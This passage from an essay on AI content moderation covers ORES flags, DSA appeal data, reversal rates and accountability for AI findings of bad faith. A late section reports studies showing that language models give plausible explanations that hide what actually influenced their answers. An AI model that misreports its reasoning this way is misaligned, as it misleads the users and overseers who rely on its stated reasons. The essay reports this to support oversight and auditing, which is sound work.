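Wikipedia offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Its editors can choose to have coloured flags mark recent edits with high ORES damage scores, and then decide whether to revert them. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) compared edits that scored just below and just above the cut-off for a flag in 23 language editions. These edits should be about equally good, so a sudden jump in reverts at the cut-off is probably an effect of the flag. The table gives the estimates for the English edition.

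| Flag | Reverted just below the cut-off | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | About 6% | About 17% |
| Likely damaging | About 25% | About 47% |
| Very likely damaging | About 73% | About 80% |

The lowest flag roughly tripled an edit's chance of being undone. The figures for the highest flag are less reliable because bots on some editions automatically undo edits at that score. At the two lower thresholds, people decided whether to undo an edit, but their decisions depended heavily on where someone had set the threshold.

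The additional reverts don't prove that editors deferred to the flags, because a flag also draws attention to edits that nobody might otherwise have checked. Some of those reverts were surely deserved. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore looked at how often a third editor reversed a revert. For unregistered editors, this happened slightly less often when the original edit had a flag (2.8 per cent of reverts, compared with 3.1 per cent without one, at the middle cut-off). This suggests that the flags didn't cause careless reverts, but the evidence is fairly weak because the third editor may have seen the same flag, and many reverts probably never get a second look.

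Flags also affected some groups of editors more than others. At the lowest cut-off, a flag raised the share of edits undone from 4.6 to 14.3 per cent for registered editors, and from 13.5 to 19.2 per cent for unregistered ones. The gap between the two groups narrowed only because the rate rose more for registered editors. Among registered editors, the rate rose from 5.6 to 18.1 per cent for those without a profile page, who are often newcomers, and from 4.0 to 7.4 per cent for those with one.

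A flag reading "possible sealioning" might influence a volunteer even more, because she can't check from the thread whether a commenter is sincere, whereas an editor can often check whether a change damaged an article. Once she has seen the flag, the commenter's politeness may look like a tactic.

### Referral by doubt or by severity

Platforms have often sent reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared this with sending the comments with the most uncertain scores. Sending the uncertain comments gave better overall results, and on familiar kinds of comments, changing how comments were chosen for review helped more than changing the model.

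The benefit of review depends on how many of the referred cases the AI would have got wrong:

accuracy with review = accuracy without review + (share referred × share of referred cases the AI would get wrong)

Suppose an AI moderator would decide 900 of 1,000 cases correctly. It refers 100 of the cases to human reviewers, including 40 it would have got wrong. If the reviewers correct all 40 and decide the other 60 correctly too, the number of correct decisions rises to 940.

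This formula assumes that reviewers are always right, which Kivlichan and colleagues call a simplification. If the reviewers decide 80 of the 100 cases correctly, the total is 920. If they decide 60 correctly, the review doesn't improve the total, because the AI would also have got 60 right. When the cases concern bad faith, people can dispute even how many decisions were correct.

Referral by doubt also leaves out how much a mistake would harm the user. Suppose the AI moderator is 97 per cent sure that one member deserves a permanent ban and 55 per cent sure that another member's reply should be removed. Referral by doubt would send only the reply to a person. But if the board considers a wrongful ban 50 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the expected harm is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 for the ban and 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 for the removal, so the ban needs a reviewer more.

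Referring cases by severity would send bans to a human reviewer. The European Union's data protection law takes this approach by restricting fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and Meta does so by having only people decide appeals against disabled accounts. But small penalties can add up to a severe one. If a third removal leads to a ban, the person reviewing the ban also has to review the three removals, or she will be relying on decisions that nobody has checked.

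Neither rule catches an AI moderator's confident mistakes when the consequences are minor, such as removing every post that contains "any evidence". To find these, a board has to review some of the cases that the AI decided alone. *ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets Wikipedia editors examine edits on which the community and the ORES model disagreed, including edits that ORES scored as damaging but nobody undid within a year. The nutrition board could review a random sample instead, since a wrongly removed comment may go unnoticed.

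Moderators can also decide in advance when to trust the AI, which *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) calls conditional delegation. The nutrition board could let its AI moderator remove forbidden links but require a person to make any finding of bad faith. This would send people some easy cases, but it wouldn't depend on the AI's confidence, which has been a poor guide to whether people disagree. The board could combine these approaches by having people review every ban, every finding of bad faith, doubtful removals, and a random sample of the rest.

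### How many hours review takes

Suppose a platform has 10,000 cases a day and refers 10 per cent of them to three reviewers, who each spend two minutes on a case:

1,000 cases × 3 reviewers × 2 minutes = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours

If each reviewer can do six hours of this work a day, the platform needs 17 reviewers each day. The total hours rise in proportion to the share of cases referred and the time spent on each.

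| Share referred | Hours a day at 2 minutes | Hours a day at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 250 |
| 10% | 100 | 500 |
| 30% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 60% | 600 | 3,000 |

Crowdworkers in the Venire study took about 30 seconds per comment, so two minutes would be more than enough to judge whether a comment is rude. It is probably too little time to judge bad faith, because a reviewer has to read the whole thread and perhaps look for similar ones.

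If one person spent two minutes on each case, deciding all 10,000 would take about 333 hours. Sending 30 per cent to panels of three would save only a tenth of that time, and sending 60 per cent would take nearly twice as long as using no AI. Venire keeps the first reviewer, so its panels add to the 333 hours. At a 30 per cent referral rate, they would add 100 to 200 hours, depending on how often the second moderator disagreed with the first.

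A platform can save some time by calling a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. If they disagree half the time, the 100 hours fall to about 83. Referring fewer cases can save much more. A company that is cutting its review staff, as Meta has, may be tempted to set its referral rate by how many reviewers remain. Publishing the rate alongside the number of reviewers would make this easier to spot.

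A small board can be more thorough. If the nutrition board receives 20 reports a day and refers two of them to three volunteers for ten minutes each, the reviews take one hour of volunteer time a day. The difficulty is getting three of its five volunteers to vote while the thread is still active. Until they vote, the board could ask the man to stop addressing the woman, which would give her some peace and do him little harm if the panel decides in his favour.

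## What do appeal outcomes show?

Large platforms let users appeal moderation decisions, and many publish enough data to calculate a reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU had appealed 165 million decisions to platforms since the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply, and that platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30 per cent. This doesn't mean that platforms get 30 per cent of all decisions wrong, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of users.

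The Commission found that in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, and 1 per cent to remove content that someone had reported as illegal.

### The right to appeal under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge, about a decision to remove or demote a post, suspend an account or stop someone earning money. A person who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must give reasons for its decision on the complaint. Qualified staff must supervise that decision, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means".

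The article doesn't specify how much a person has to do. A reviewer clearly does enough if she reads the whole thread and writes to the man. She may also satisfy the wording by approving an AI's recommendation in five seconds, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that she would then miss many of the AI's mistakes.

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays most of the cost, and the user pays nothing or a nominal fee. A user who loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless the body finds that he "manifestly acted in bad faith", so the body occasionally has to make the same kind of judgment as the nutrition board. It normally has 90 days to decide. Both sides must engage with it in good faith, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. The user can still go to court.

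Small companies are exempt from both articles, so an independent nutrition forum would probably not have to offer its members either kind of appeal. If the forum is on Reddit, Reddit has these duties, but it is less clear how they apply to a volunteer's decision.

### Appeals to Facebook

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for the EU in the first half of 2025. The percentages below come from its counts for ordinary posts, which exclude advertisements and Marketplace listings. They are approximate because some appeals concerned posts Meta had removed before the period began.

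| Reason for removal | Removals made by automation | Removals appealed | Appeals that restored the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% |
| Restricted goods and services | 71% | 13% | 39% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 24% | 54% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% |
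| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3% | 94% |
| All reasons | 81% | 9% | 35% |

Bullying and harassment is the category closest to bad faith. People made most of the removals in this category, and users appealed nearly one in four, but fewer than one in five appeals succeeded. Perhaps the removals were mostly right and users resent being called bullies. A second reviewer with the same policy and text may also tend to repeat the first one's judgment.

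About 94 per cent of appeals against cybersecurity removals succeeded, but Meta restored fewer than 39,000 of the roughly 1.58 million posts it had removed, or about 2.5 per cent, after appeals. The other posts may have deserved removal, or the people who posted them may not have noticed it or thought an appeal worth the trouble.

Meta also closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in those six months. Users appealed 3.8 million closures, and Meta restored about 862,000 accounts, a reversal rate of 23 per cent.

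People who complained that Meta had left a post up succeeded much less often than people whose posts it had removed. They made 1.9 million complaints about ordinary posts, and only about 10 per cent led to a removal. If Facebook had rejected the woman's report about the sixth reply, her appeal would have been one of these complaints.

### Rulings and defaults outside the platforms

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies certified under Article 21, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its reviewers decide whether a platform followed its own policies, with some reference to human rights. They need to see the post, but platforms often don't send it. If a platform hasn't sent the content after 30 days, the centre may make a default decision in the user's favour.

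Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers just over 10,200 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59 per cent of them. The other 7,378 decisions were defaults, which show only that the platform failed to supply the content. Counting them as reversals would inflate the overturn rate to 88 per cent.

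| Dispute | Decisions after reviewing content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left a post up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

When users challenged removals, the centre overturned Facebook's decision in 55 per cent of the cases it reviewed, TikTok's in 49 per cent and Instagram's in 47 per cent. For posts that the platforms had left up, it overturned Instagram's decision in 71 per cent of cases, TikTok's in 63 per cent, Facebook's in 55 per cent and YouTube's in 53 per cent.

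The type of violation mattered more than the platform. Among posts left up, the centre overturned 80 per cent of decisions about fraud and 70 per cent of those about hate speech, but only 31 per cent of those about misinformation. For bullying and harassment, it overturned 17 of 40 removals and 29 of 79 decisions to leave a post up. Meta's own appeals process restored a much smaller share of posts removed for bullying and harassment, but the centre's 40 removal cases, drawn from several platforms, are too few for a firm comparison.

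Organisations that monitor hate speech brought many of the cases about posts left up. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 cases from three of them and overturned the platform's decision in 68 per cent, rising to 84 per cent for one of the three, the Slovak association digiQ. These organisations know the policies and look for posts that clearly break them, so their success is weak evidence about the millions of posts that nobody challenges.

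Another body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded proceedings, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights. The figure was 72.1 per cent where the body carried out a substantive legal review. But in cases about restricted content where User Rights needed to see the material, it decided 66 per cent on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. According to the Commission's announcement, outside bodies reversed platforms' decisions in 52 per cent of closed cases in the first half of 2025, but this figure does not separate rulings from defaults.

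Winning an appeal often doesn't change how the platform treats the content. User Rights calculated that the final treatment matched its recommendation in close to 90 per cent of TikTok cases and about 13 per cent of Meta cases, including cases in which it had agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7 per cent of those against Meta. Some of these successes came before any ruling, because the platform reversed its decision after seeing the complainant's explanation. This settled more than half of all cases at one platform and about 2 per cent at another.

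Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts. The Board chooses its cases, so its reversal rate is an even poorer guide to ordinary moderation. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* separately categorizes as summary decisions the cases in which Meta reversed its own decision after the Board had selected them.

### Does anyone count trolling separately?

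Neither Meta's breakdown nor Appeals Centre Europe's has a category for trolling or bad faith. Platforms also have to file their moderation decisions in a public EU database, and the European Commission's *API and Schema* doesn't list trolling among the database's categories. A platform that removed the sixth reply would probably have to file the decision under "Cyber violence" or "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

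Platforms had to publish their first transparency reports in a newer common format by February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) notes that researchers can now compare the number of decisions in each category across platforms. But the template, which Lexaris reproduces, breaks down complaints by the type of decision, such as a removal or an account suspension, instead of the type of violation. A platform could fill it in correctly without revealing how often it reverses findings of harassment.

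Jodel, an app for anonymous local discussion, publishes figures on trolling. Its *July 2025* (2026) covers Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2025, when users filed 1.4 million reports of "trolling and disruptive behavior", about a fifth of all reports. Jodel acted on 70 per cent of them, after an average of 32 minutes. Users chose the category when they reported a post, so the figures reflect what they called trolling. Jodel gives no figures for appeals.

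### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly, and a perfect reviewer hears the appeals. If users appeal 10 per cent of the wrong removals but only 1 per cent of the correct ones, the reviewer receives 1,000 justified appeals and 900 unjustified ones, and reverses 53 per cent of the removals she reviews. If users appeal 10 per cent of both, she receives 1,000 justified appeals and 9,000 unjustified ones, and reverses 10 per cent.

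The platform made the same 10,000 mistakes in both cases, and 9,000 of them stand because nobody appealed. If the platform halved its mistakes and people kept appealing at the rates in the first example, the reversal rate would fall from 53 to about 34 per cent. An outsider who saw only the lower rate couldn't tell whether the platform had become more accurate or more people were appealing correct decisions.

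A platform can estimate its error rate by checking a random sample of its decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Meta publishes such an estimate, called precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of the content Meta acted on that broke its rules. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. About 9 per cent of actions on Facebook were therefore mistakes by Meta's standard, close to the 10 per cent in the example.

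Meta has published other figures that seem very different. The four below come from its EU report for Facebook, its enforcement report and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Figure | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 35% restored | Appeals in the EU against removals of ordinary Facebook posts | First half of 2025 |
| 4.1% overturned | Automated actions on Facebook and Instagram, whether or not anyone appealed | First half of 2025 |
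| About 9% mistaken | Content that Meta acted on worldwide on Facebook | End of first half of 2026 |
| Less than 0.1% wrongly removed | Everything people posted worldwide on Facebook and Instagram | Third quarter of 2025 |

All four figures can be accurate. The last is tiny because it is a share of all posts, including those on which Meta took no action. Meta put that total at hundreds of billions for the quarter, and 0.1 per cent of 100 billion is 100 million, so even this figure could mean a very large number of wrongful removals.

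Meta calls the second figure, its automation overturn rate, only an approximate indicator of accuracy, because "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9 per cent in Slovenian to 24.7 per cent in Maltese, with English at 10.7 and Italian at 23.1. The systems may be less accurate in Maltese and Italian, but the Italian rate would also be higher than the English rate if the systems were equally accurate in both languages and Italian speakers appealed more often.

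The choice of denominator can also make an appeals process look more lenient than it is. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals against decisions on users' reports. The company, which owns Tumblr, rejected only two of them, or 1 per cent, but it approved none and classed the other 159 as invalid.

### What a reversal means in a contested case

In all these examples, each removal is either right or wrong. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of a large moderation team would remove the man's sixth reply and 40 per cent would keep it. One moderator removes it, he appeals, and the team picks a second moderator at random. There is a 40 per cent chance that she restores the reply. Over many such cases, the team would reverse about 40 per cent of appealed removals, even though nobody had misread the thread or pressed the wrong button.

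Checking a random sample wouldn't solve this. If one moderator rechecked each removal, she would mark 40 per cent of these as mistakes too, because the moderators themselves disagree. To distinguish mistakes from disagreements, a platform has to ask several people about each sampled case.

A second appeal would also help the man regardless of its merits, raising his chance of getting the reply back from 40 to 64 per cent if the reviewers are independent. A third would raise it to 78 per cent. A team that allows repeated appeals in contested cases will therefore favour the most persistent users, which is awkward when the complaint is about persistence. A panel that hears one appeal avoids this.

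A reversal restores the man's reply and shows that at least one moderator thought it acceptable. Neither a reversal nor a failed appeal establishes whether he was sincere. A notice that the first moderator "made a mistake" would be misleading if the second simply tolerates more persistence.

The platform learns more from the reason for a reversal than from the reversal itself. As in other disagreements between moderators, the second moderator may have noticed a post that the first overlooked, or interpreted "good faith" differently. An appeal can also bring new evidence. If the man has since sent a screenshot of the paywall, the first decision may have been reasonable given what the moderator knew, and the team should consider asking for such evidence before it removes anything. If the platform records all three kinds of reversal simply as errors, it can't tell what needs fixing.

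### How people experience appeals

Even an appeal process that corrects mistakes may not seem fair to the people who use it. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment on contesting an automated moderation decision. The experiment compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal, and participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision seemed and how much control they felt. None of the forms of appeal improved these ratings.

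The appeals that participants wrote suggest a reason. Many disputed the decision itself, but some objected to the use of automation, to the platform's inconsistency, or to moderating such content at all. A reviewer who can only restore or remove one post can't resolve those complaints. The experiment measured how people felt about the process, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to correct wrong decisions.

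In *Contestability for Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held design workshops to ask members of communities that had had trouble with social media moderation what they would prefer. Participants wanted more representation for people like them in the process, better communication, and more compassion in how platforms treat users. Workshops like these can't show which designs work, but much of what participants wanted concerned how decisions are made, which a higher reversal rate would not change.

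Atreja, Im and colleagues (2024) worked with Reddit moderators and found that these volunteers put considerable effort into investigating ban appeals and wanted to keep control of each decision. The researchers built *AppealMod*, which asks banned users for more information before a moderator sees their appeal. They expected many insincere or abusive users to give up at this stage.

A four-month trial in a community of more than 29 million users randomly assigned appeals to AppealMod or the old process. With AppealMod, moderators saw only 30 per cent of the initial appeals and fewer than 10 per cent of those with toxic wording, but they granted roughly as many appeals as under the old process.

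The experiment also illustrates how an appeals process can change the reversal rate. If moderators had granted 10 of every 100 appeals under the old process, they would grant about 10 of the 30 that reached them under the new one. The rate would rise from 10 to about 33 per cent, even though the original bans were no better or worse.

Different kinds of people may succeed even when the number of appeals granted stays the same. A sincere user who writes poorly or has little time might give up, while a more fluent user succeeds. In disputes about bad faith, the extra questions may also favor the wrong people, because they deter impatient users and sealioners are patient. But the questions would give the man in the salt thread a chance to explain that he couldn't open the link.

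### Appeals decided by AI

If a language model reviews an appeal against its own decision using the same text and instructions, it will usually repeat that decision, whether right or wrong. Its reversal rate would then be close to zero, which an outsider could easily mistake for a sign of accuracy. The second review would be more useful if a different model did it or the user provided new evidence.

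Some users believe that AI already decides their appeals. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several cases from the New York Times. In one, Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin describes the appeal as automated. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

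This is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Both could be true if a person approved an AI's recommendation. Meta's spokesman replied that older tools had banned all five accounts that the newspaper raised, and that the company's new systems made fewer mistakes than people. His reply didn't address who or what rejected the appeals. A few cases that reporters selected also can't show how often this happens.

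Since Hanson was in the EU, Article 21 allowed her to go to an outside body, but this probably wouldn't have helped much. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. She would most likely have received a default decision in her favour, which Meta could ignore. Athenia Rodney, an event organiser in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers took them over, and recovered them only when the newspaper intervened. Even a European in her position couldn't have used the centre, because it doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts.

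Appeals are few enough for people to review. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU filed about 6 million appeals against removals of ordinary posts and closures of accounts. At two minutes each, these would take about 202,000 hours. If each reviewer worked six hours a day for 125 days, 270 reviewers could decide them all in those six months. At ten minutes each, it would take about 1,350 reviewers. Meta said at the time that its safety and security team had around 40,000 people. It also reported a median time of 0.9 hours for deciding complaints on Facebook and Instagram, which human reviewers could match if the queue was short.

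In October 2025 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding under the DSA that Meta's appeals didn't let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Irish regulator had passed on dozens of user complaints. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeals since the DSA came into force. The finding isn't a ruling, but the defect it describes would be especially serious in disputes about bad faith. A reviewer can often recognise a wrongly removed photograph by looking at it again, but if the man in the salt thread can't add an explanation, the reviewer has only the same eight posts, which were consistent with both stories the first time.

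## What would make a contested AI decision accountable?

Accountability in Bovens's sense would require an explanation of the decision, a chance for others to question and judge it, and possible consequences. Suppose the nutrition board's AI moderator removes the man's sixth reply, records the reason as "bad faith" and tells him so. The five volunteers then split three to two over whether the removal was right. An appeal can restore the reply without anyone having to explain the removal or change how the AI moderator treats the next persistent questioner.

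### One finding of bad faith

The volunteers who switched the AI moderator on owe the man an explanation. If they use Reddit's Rules Hub, they can explain the rule they wrote and their choice to let the system remove posts on its own, but only Reddit can explain how the model works and how much of the thread it received. According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, platforms have often refused to describe their automated moderation or have made misleading statements about it. The team's disagreement also makes the explanation harder. A notice that treats his persistence as proof of pretence gives only one side's reading, so an honest account has to mention the disagreement.

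The man should be able to question the finding, and the woman should have the same right if the AI moderator leaves the reply up. He can ask which posts the AI moderator read and how it interpreted "good faith", though questioning the volunteers won't reveal his purpose, because they don't know it. A sealioner could use this stage to keep people answering him, so the board could allow each side one written set of questions and promise to answer it in full.

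Judging the decision is harder, because a reviewer can't call it wrong just because they disagree when other competent people think it was right. English courts face a similar problem when they review officials' discretion. Since a 1948 case about a town that barred children from cinemas on Sundays, they have generally overturned the substance of such a decision only if no reasonable authority could have made it. A reviewer on the nutrition board could likewise check whether the AI moderator read the whole thread, followed the team's published reading of the rule, and reached a result that some of the volunteers would defend. The last test is lenient. If the volunteers split three to two, removing the reply and keeping it both pass, so the man has no remedy whichever the AI moderator chose. A board that reviews decisions this leniently should let its AI moderator impose only minor penalties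 on him.

Restoring the reply would help the man, but the decision-maker would face no consequences. In a contested case it is also unclear who deserves a penalty, since it is possible that nobody did anything wrong. The board can instead attach consequences to failures that both sides would recognise, such as a notice without reasons, and to patterns across many cases. For example, it might decide in advance that if an audit finds that most moderators would reverse more than a tenth of the AI moderator's removals for bad faith, the AI may then only recommend such removals, not carry them out. Changing a setting in Rules Hub would impose this limit.

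### How much to hand over

The case against letting AI judge motive at all begins with what the accused person is owed. Deciding that someone is lying about why he is there means judging his character, and he can reasonably want that judgment to come from a person who can hear him out. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, doesn't reject all such delegation, but it urges companies to adopt the Santa Clara Principles, which might rule it out. Under these principles, a company should use automation to identify or remove content, "whether supplemented by human review or not", only when it has sufficiently high confidence in the system's accuracy. Nobody has good grounds for such confidence in AI findings of bad faith, so a literal reading would rule out even flagging a comment as "possible sealioning".

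In 2020, EFF asked platforms to treat the automated moderation they were adopting during the pandemic as temporary. The request covered moderation in general. *Who watches the automated watchmen*, by Checkstep, which sells moderation services, compared this to asking someone who had just switched to GPS to go back to a paper map. The comparison explains why platforms won't give up automation but doesn't show that they should keep it. A better objection is that banning delegation doesn't guarantee careful human judgment. On a platform with millions of reports, a ban may lead to a hurried decision or none, and the woman's report may go unread.

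York and McSherry's first recommendation is that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. Software can flag and prioritize posts, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. Wikipedians have expressed a similar preference. For *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 people with a stake in ORES, including editors, software developers and researchers. One of the five values the interviewees shared was to "maintain human judgement as the final authority". The interviewers admitted that newcomers, who have much to lose from a wrong score, were especially hard to recruit. ORES's creator was both an interviewee and a co-author of the paper, though he did not help write the results.

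If AI only advises, a person can still ask the man whether he hit a paywall. But people often follow wrong advice from AI, so she may have the final say only formally. If a volunteer approves removals as fast as they arrive, the AI moderator's decisions will look like hers. The Wikipedians also wanted ORES to reduce the work of maintaining the encyclopedia, but checking every recommendation thoroughly saves little work.

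A third option is to let the AI moderator decide and give people a right to appeal. Iramina, Spencer-Smith and Yan recommend that regulators require platforms to disclose how they use automated moderation, let users demand human review of automated decisions, and quickly restore legitimate posts. The DSA's rules on complaints are already a step toward this. Appeals focus human reviewers' time on cases that somebody cares about, but the wrongly accused have to start the process, and most never do. This is particularly worrying for judgments of bad faith, because a sealioner will readily appeal, while a newly diagnosed patient who learns that the board considers him a fraud may leave.

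Even Meta, which has moved much of its moderation to AI, promises to keep people for the most complex decisions, so the case for full delegation rests mainly on the faults of human moderators. Volunteers often disagree with one another and can remove a comment without giving a reason. A board can have a model judge the same thread a hundred times in an afternoon, changing one detail each time, but a volunteer can't forget the thread and judge it afresh. If human discretion is already opaque and uneven, adding a person may bring delay and inconsistency without making the decision more accountable.

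This argument deserves more credit than it usually gets, but showing that an AI moderator can be tested doesn't show that it would pass. Somebody has to run the tests and be able to act on the results, and the board needs human verdicts to compare with the model's. Its members may also change their minds about how much persistence to tolerate, and if people no longer judge any cases, the AI moderator can keep applying a reading of "good faith" that nobody holds any more.

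### What European law requires platforms to explain

Article 14 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a platform's terms to describe the restrictions it imposes and the tools it uses to moderate, including "algorithmic decision-making, and human review". The terms must be clear and unambiguous. "No bad faith" is easy to read but ambiguous. A board could make the rule less ambiguous by publishing a few anonymised threads and explaining which ones broke it.

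Article 14 also requires platforms to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* concludes that this requirement could in principle bring fundamental rights into disputes between platforms and users, provided that those applying it follow international and European human rights standards.

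Article 17 covers individual decisions. A platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must tell the user:

- what restriction it has imposed and, where relevant, for how long
- the facts and circumstances it relied on
- which term the post broke, and why
- whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision
- how to challenge the decision

Small companies are exempt from the DSA's rules on appeals, but not from Articles 14 and 17. An independent nutrition forum that offers its service in the EU would therefore owe the man a statement of reasons if it had his contact details.

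The duty to disclose automation is fairly easy to meet, since Article 17 doesn't expressly require the board to give the model's confidence, the volunteers' split, or how many seconds a person spent on the case. The duty to state the facts is more useful to the man. In a complaint about Facebook's moderation decisions, the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) argued that a statement must contain enough factual detail to show what led to the decision. On that reading, "You argued in bad faith" is inadequate because it gives only a conclusion. The European Commission, in its *General FAQ*, describes statements of reasons as a way to help users understand decisions and potentially challenge them. A statement that he ignored her link would give the man a specific claim to answer, rather than a bare claim about his own mind that he can only deny.

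Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to only some moderation decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

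Losing the accounts behind a business, as Camille Hanson and her husband did, might well count as a significant effect under Article 22, though losing one reply about salt is very unlikely to. Having a person approve the decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on the score. A ban that a volunteer approves because an AI moderator recommended it could raise the same issue, although it is uncertain how far the ruling extends beyond credit.

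The article may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary of that position, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected the European Parliament to settle its position in February, and negotiations between the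 institutions can begin only after that. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied as of early December 2026.

### Does the explanation match the decision?

A language model can write a statement of reasons in seconds, but those reasons may have little to do with why it reached its verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what caused the decision.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25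 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Neither experiment involved moderation, and much stronger models have since replaced these, so the percentages may no longer hold. But the results are a good reason not to treat an AI moderator's fluent explanation as evidence of what influenced its verdict.

An unfaithful explanation can still justify a decision. Suppose the notice lists the woman's link, her wish to stop and the man's next request. If all three are in the thread and together they break a published rule, the removal was correct under that rule, whatever prompted the model to make it. The explanation is a problem, though, if the model actually reacted to the man's dialect or to his doubts about the standard advice on salt, and would have allowed the same conduct from someone else. Reading the notices would not reveal this, because his notice and every other one the model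 wrote would look sound.

The board can test the model's explanation much as ORES's developers tested for bias, by changing one detail and running the case again. If the board deletes the woman's request to stop and the model still removes the reply, that request wasn't necessary for the verdict, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. If the board instead has the man defend the standard advice and the model keeps the reply, his opinion probably mattered and the explanation left it out. The board should run each version several times in case the verdicts vary.

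A forum can account for a contested AI decision only if it has kept what the model saw, including the instructions and the earlier posts. The creator of ORES had previously worked with a vandalism model whose scores were held in a temporary cache, so nobody could look them up or recreate them later. Smith and colleagues recommend that developers make the outputs of such systems permanently available and replicable. This may be difficult for a forum that rents its model from another company, since the company can withdraw the version that made the decision. Keeping removed posts for months also puts users' privacy at risk, so the forum should set a date for deleting them.

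### Auditing the cases nobody appealed

Reruns can reveal what influenced one verdict. To find out how often the AI moderator's findings of bad faith would survive human review, a platform needs an audit:

1. Draw a random sample of the posts that the AI moderator removed for bad faith, whether or not anyone appealed. Draw a second sample of reported posts that it left up.
2. Mix the two samples and give each case to several moderators with the full thread. Hide the AI moderator's verdict and the other moderators' votes.
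3. Publish how the votes split, as well as the majority's view.
4. Compare the results for different groups of users and for people on different sides of an argument.
5. Repeat the audit after any change to the model, its instructions or the context it receives.

The two samples need to be mixed because a moderator who knows that the AI moderator removed every post she is reviewing already knows its verdict on each one.

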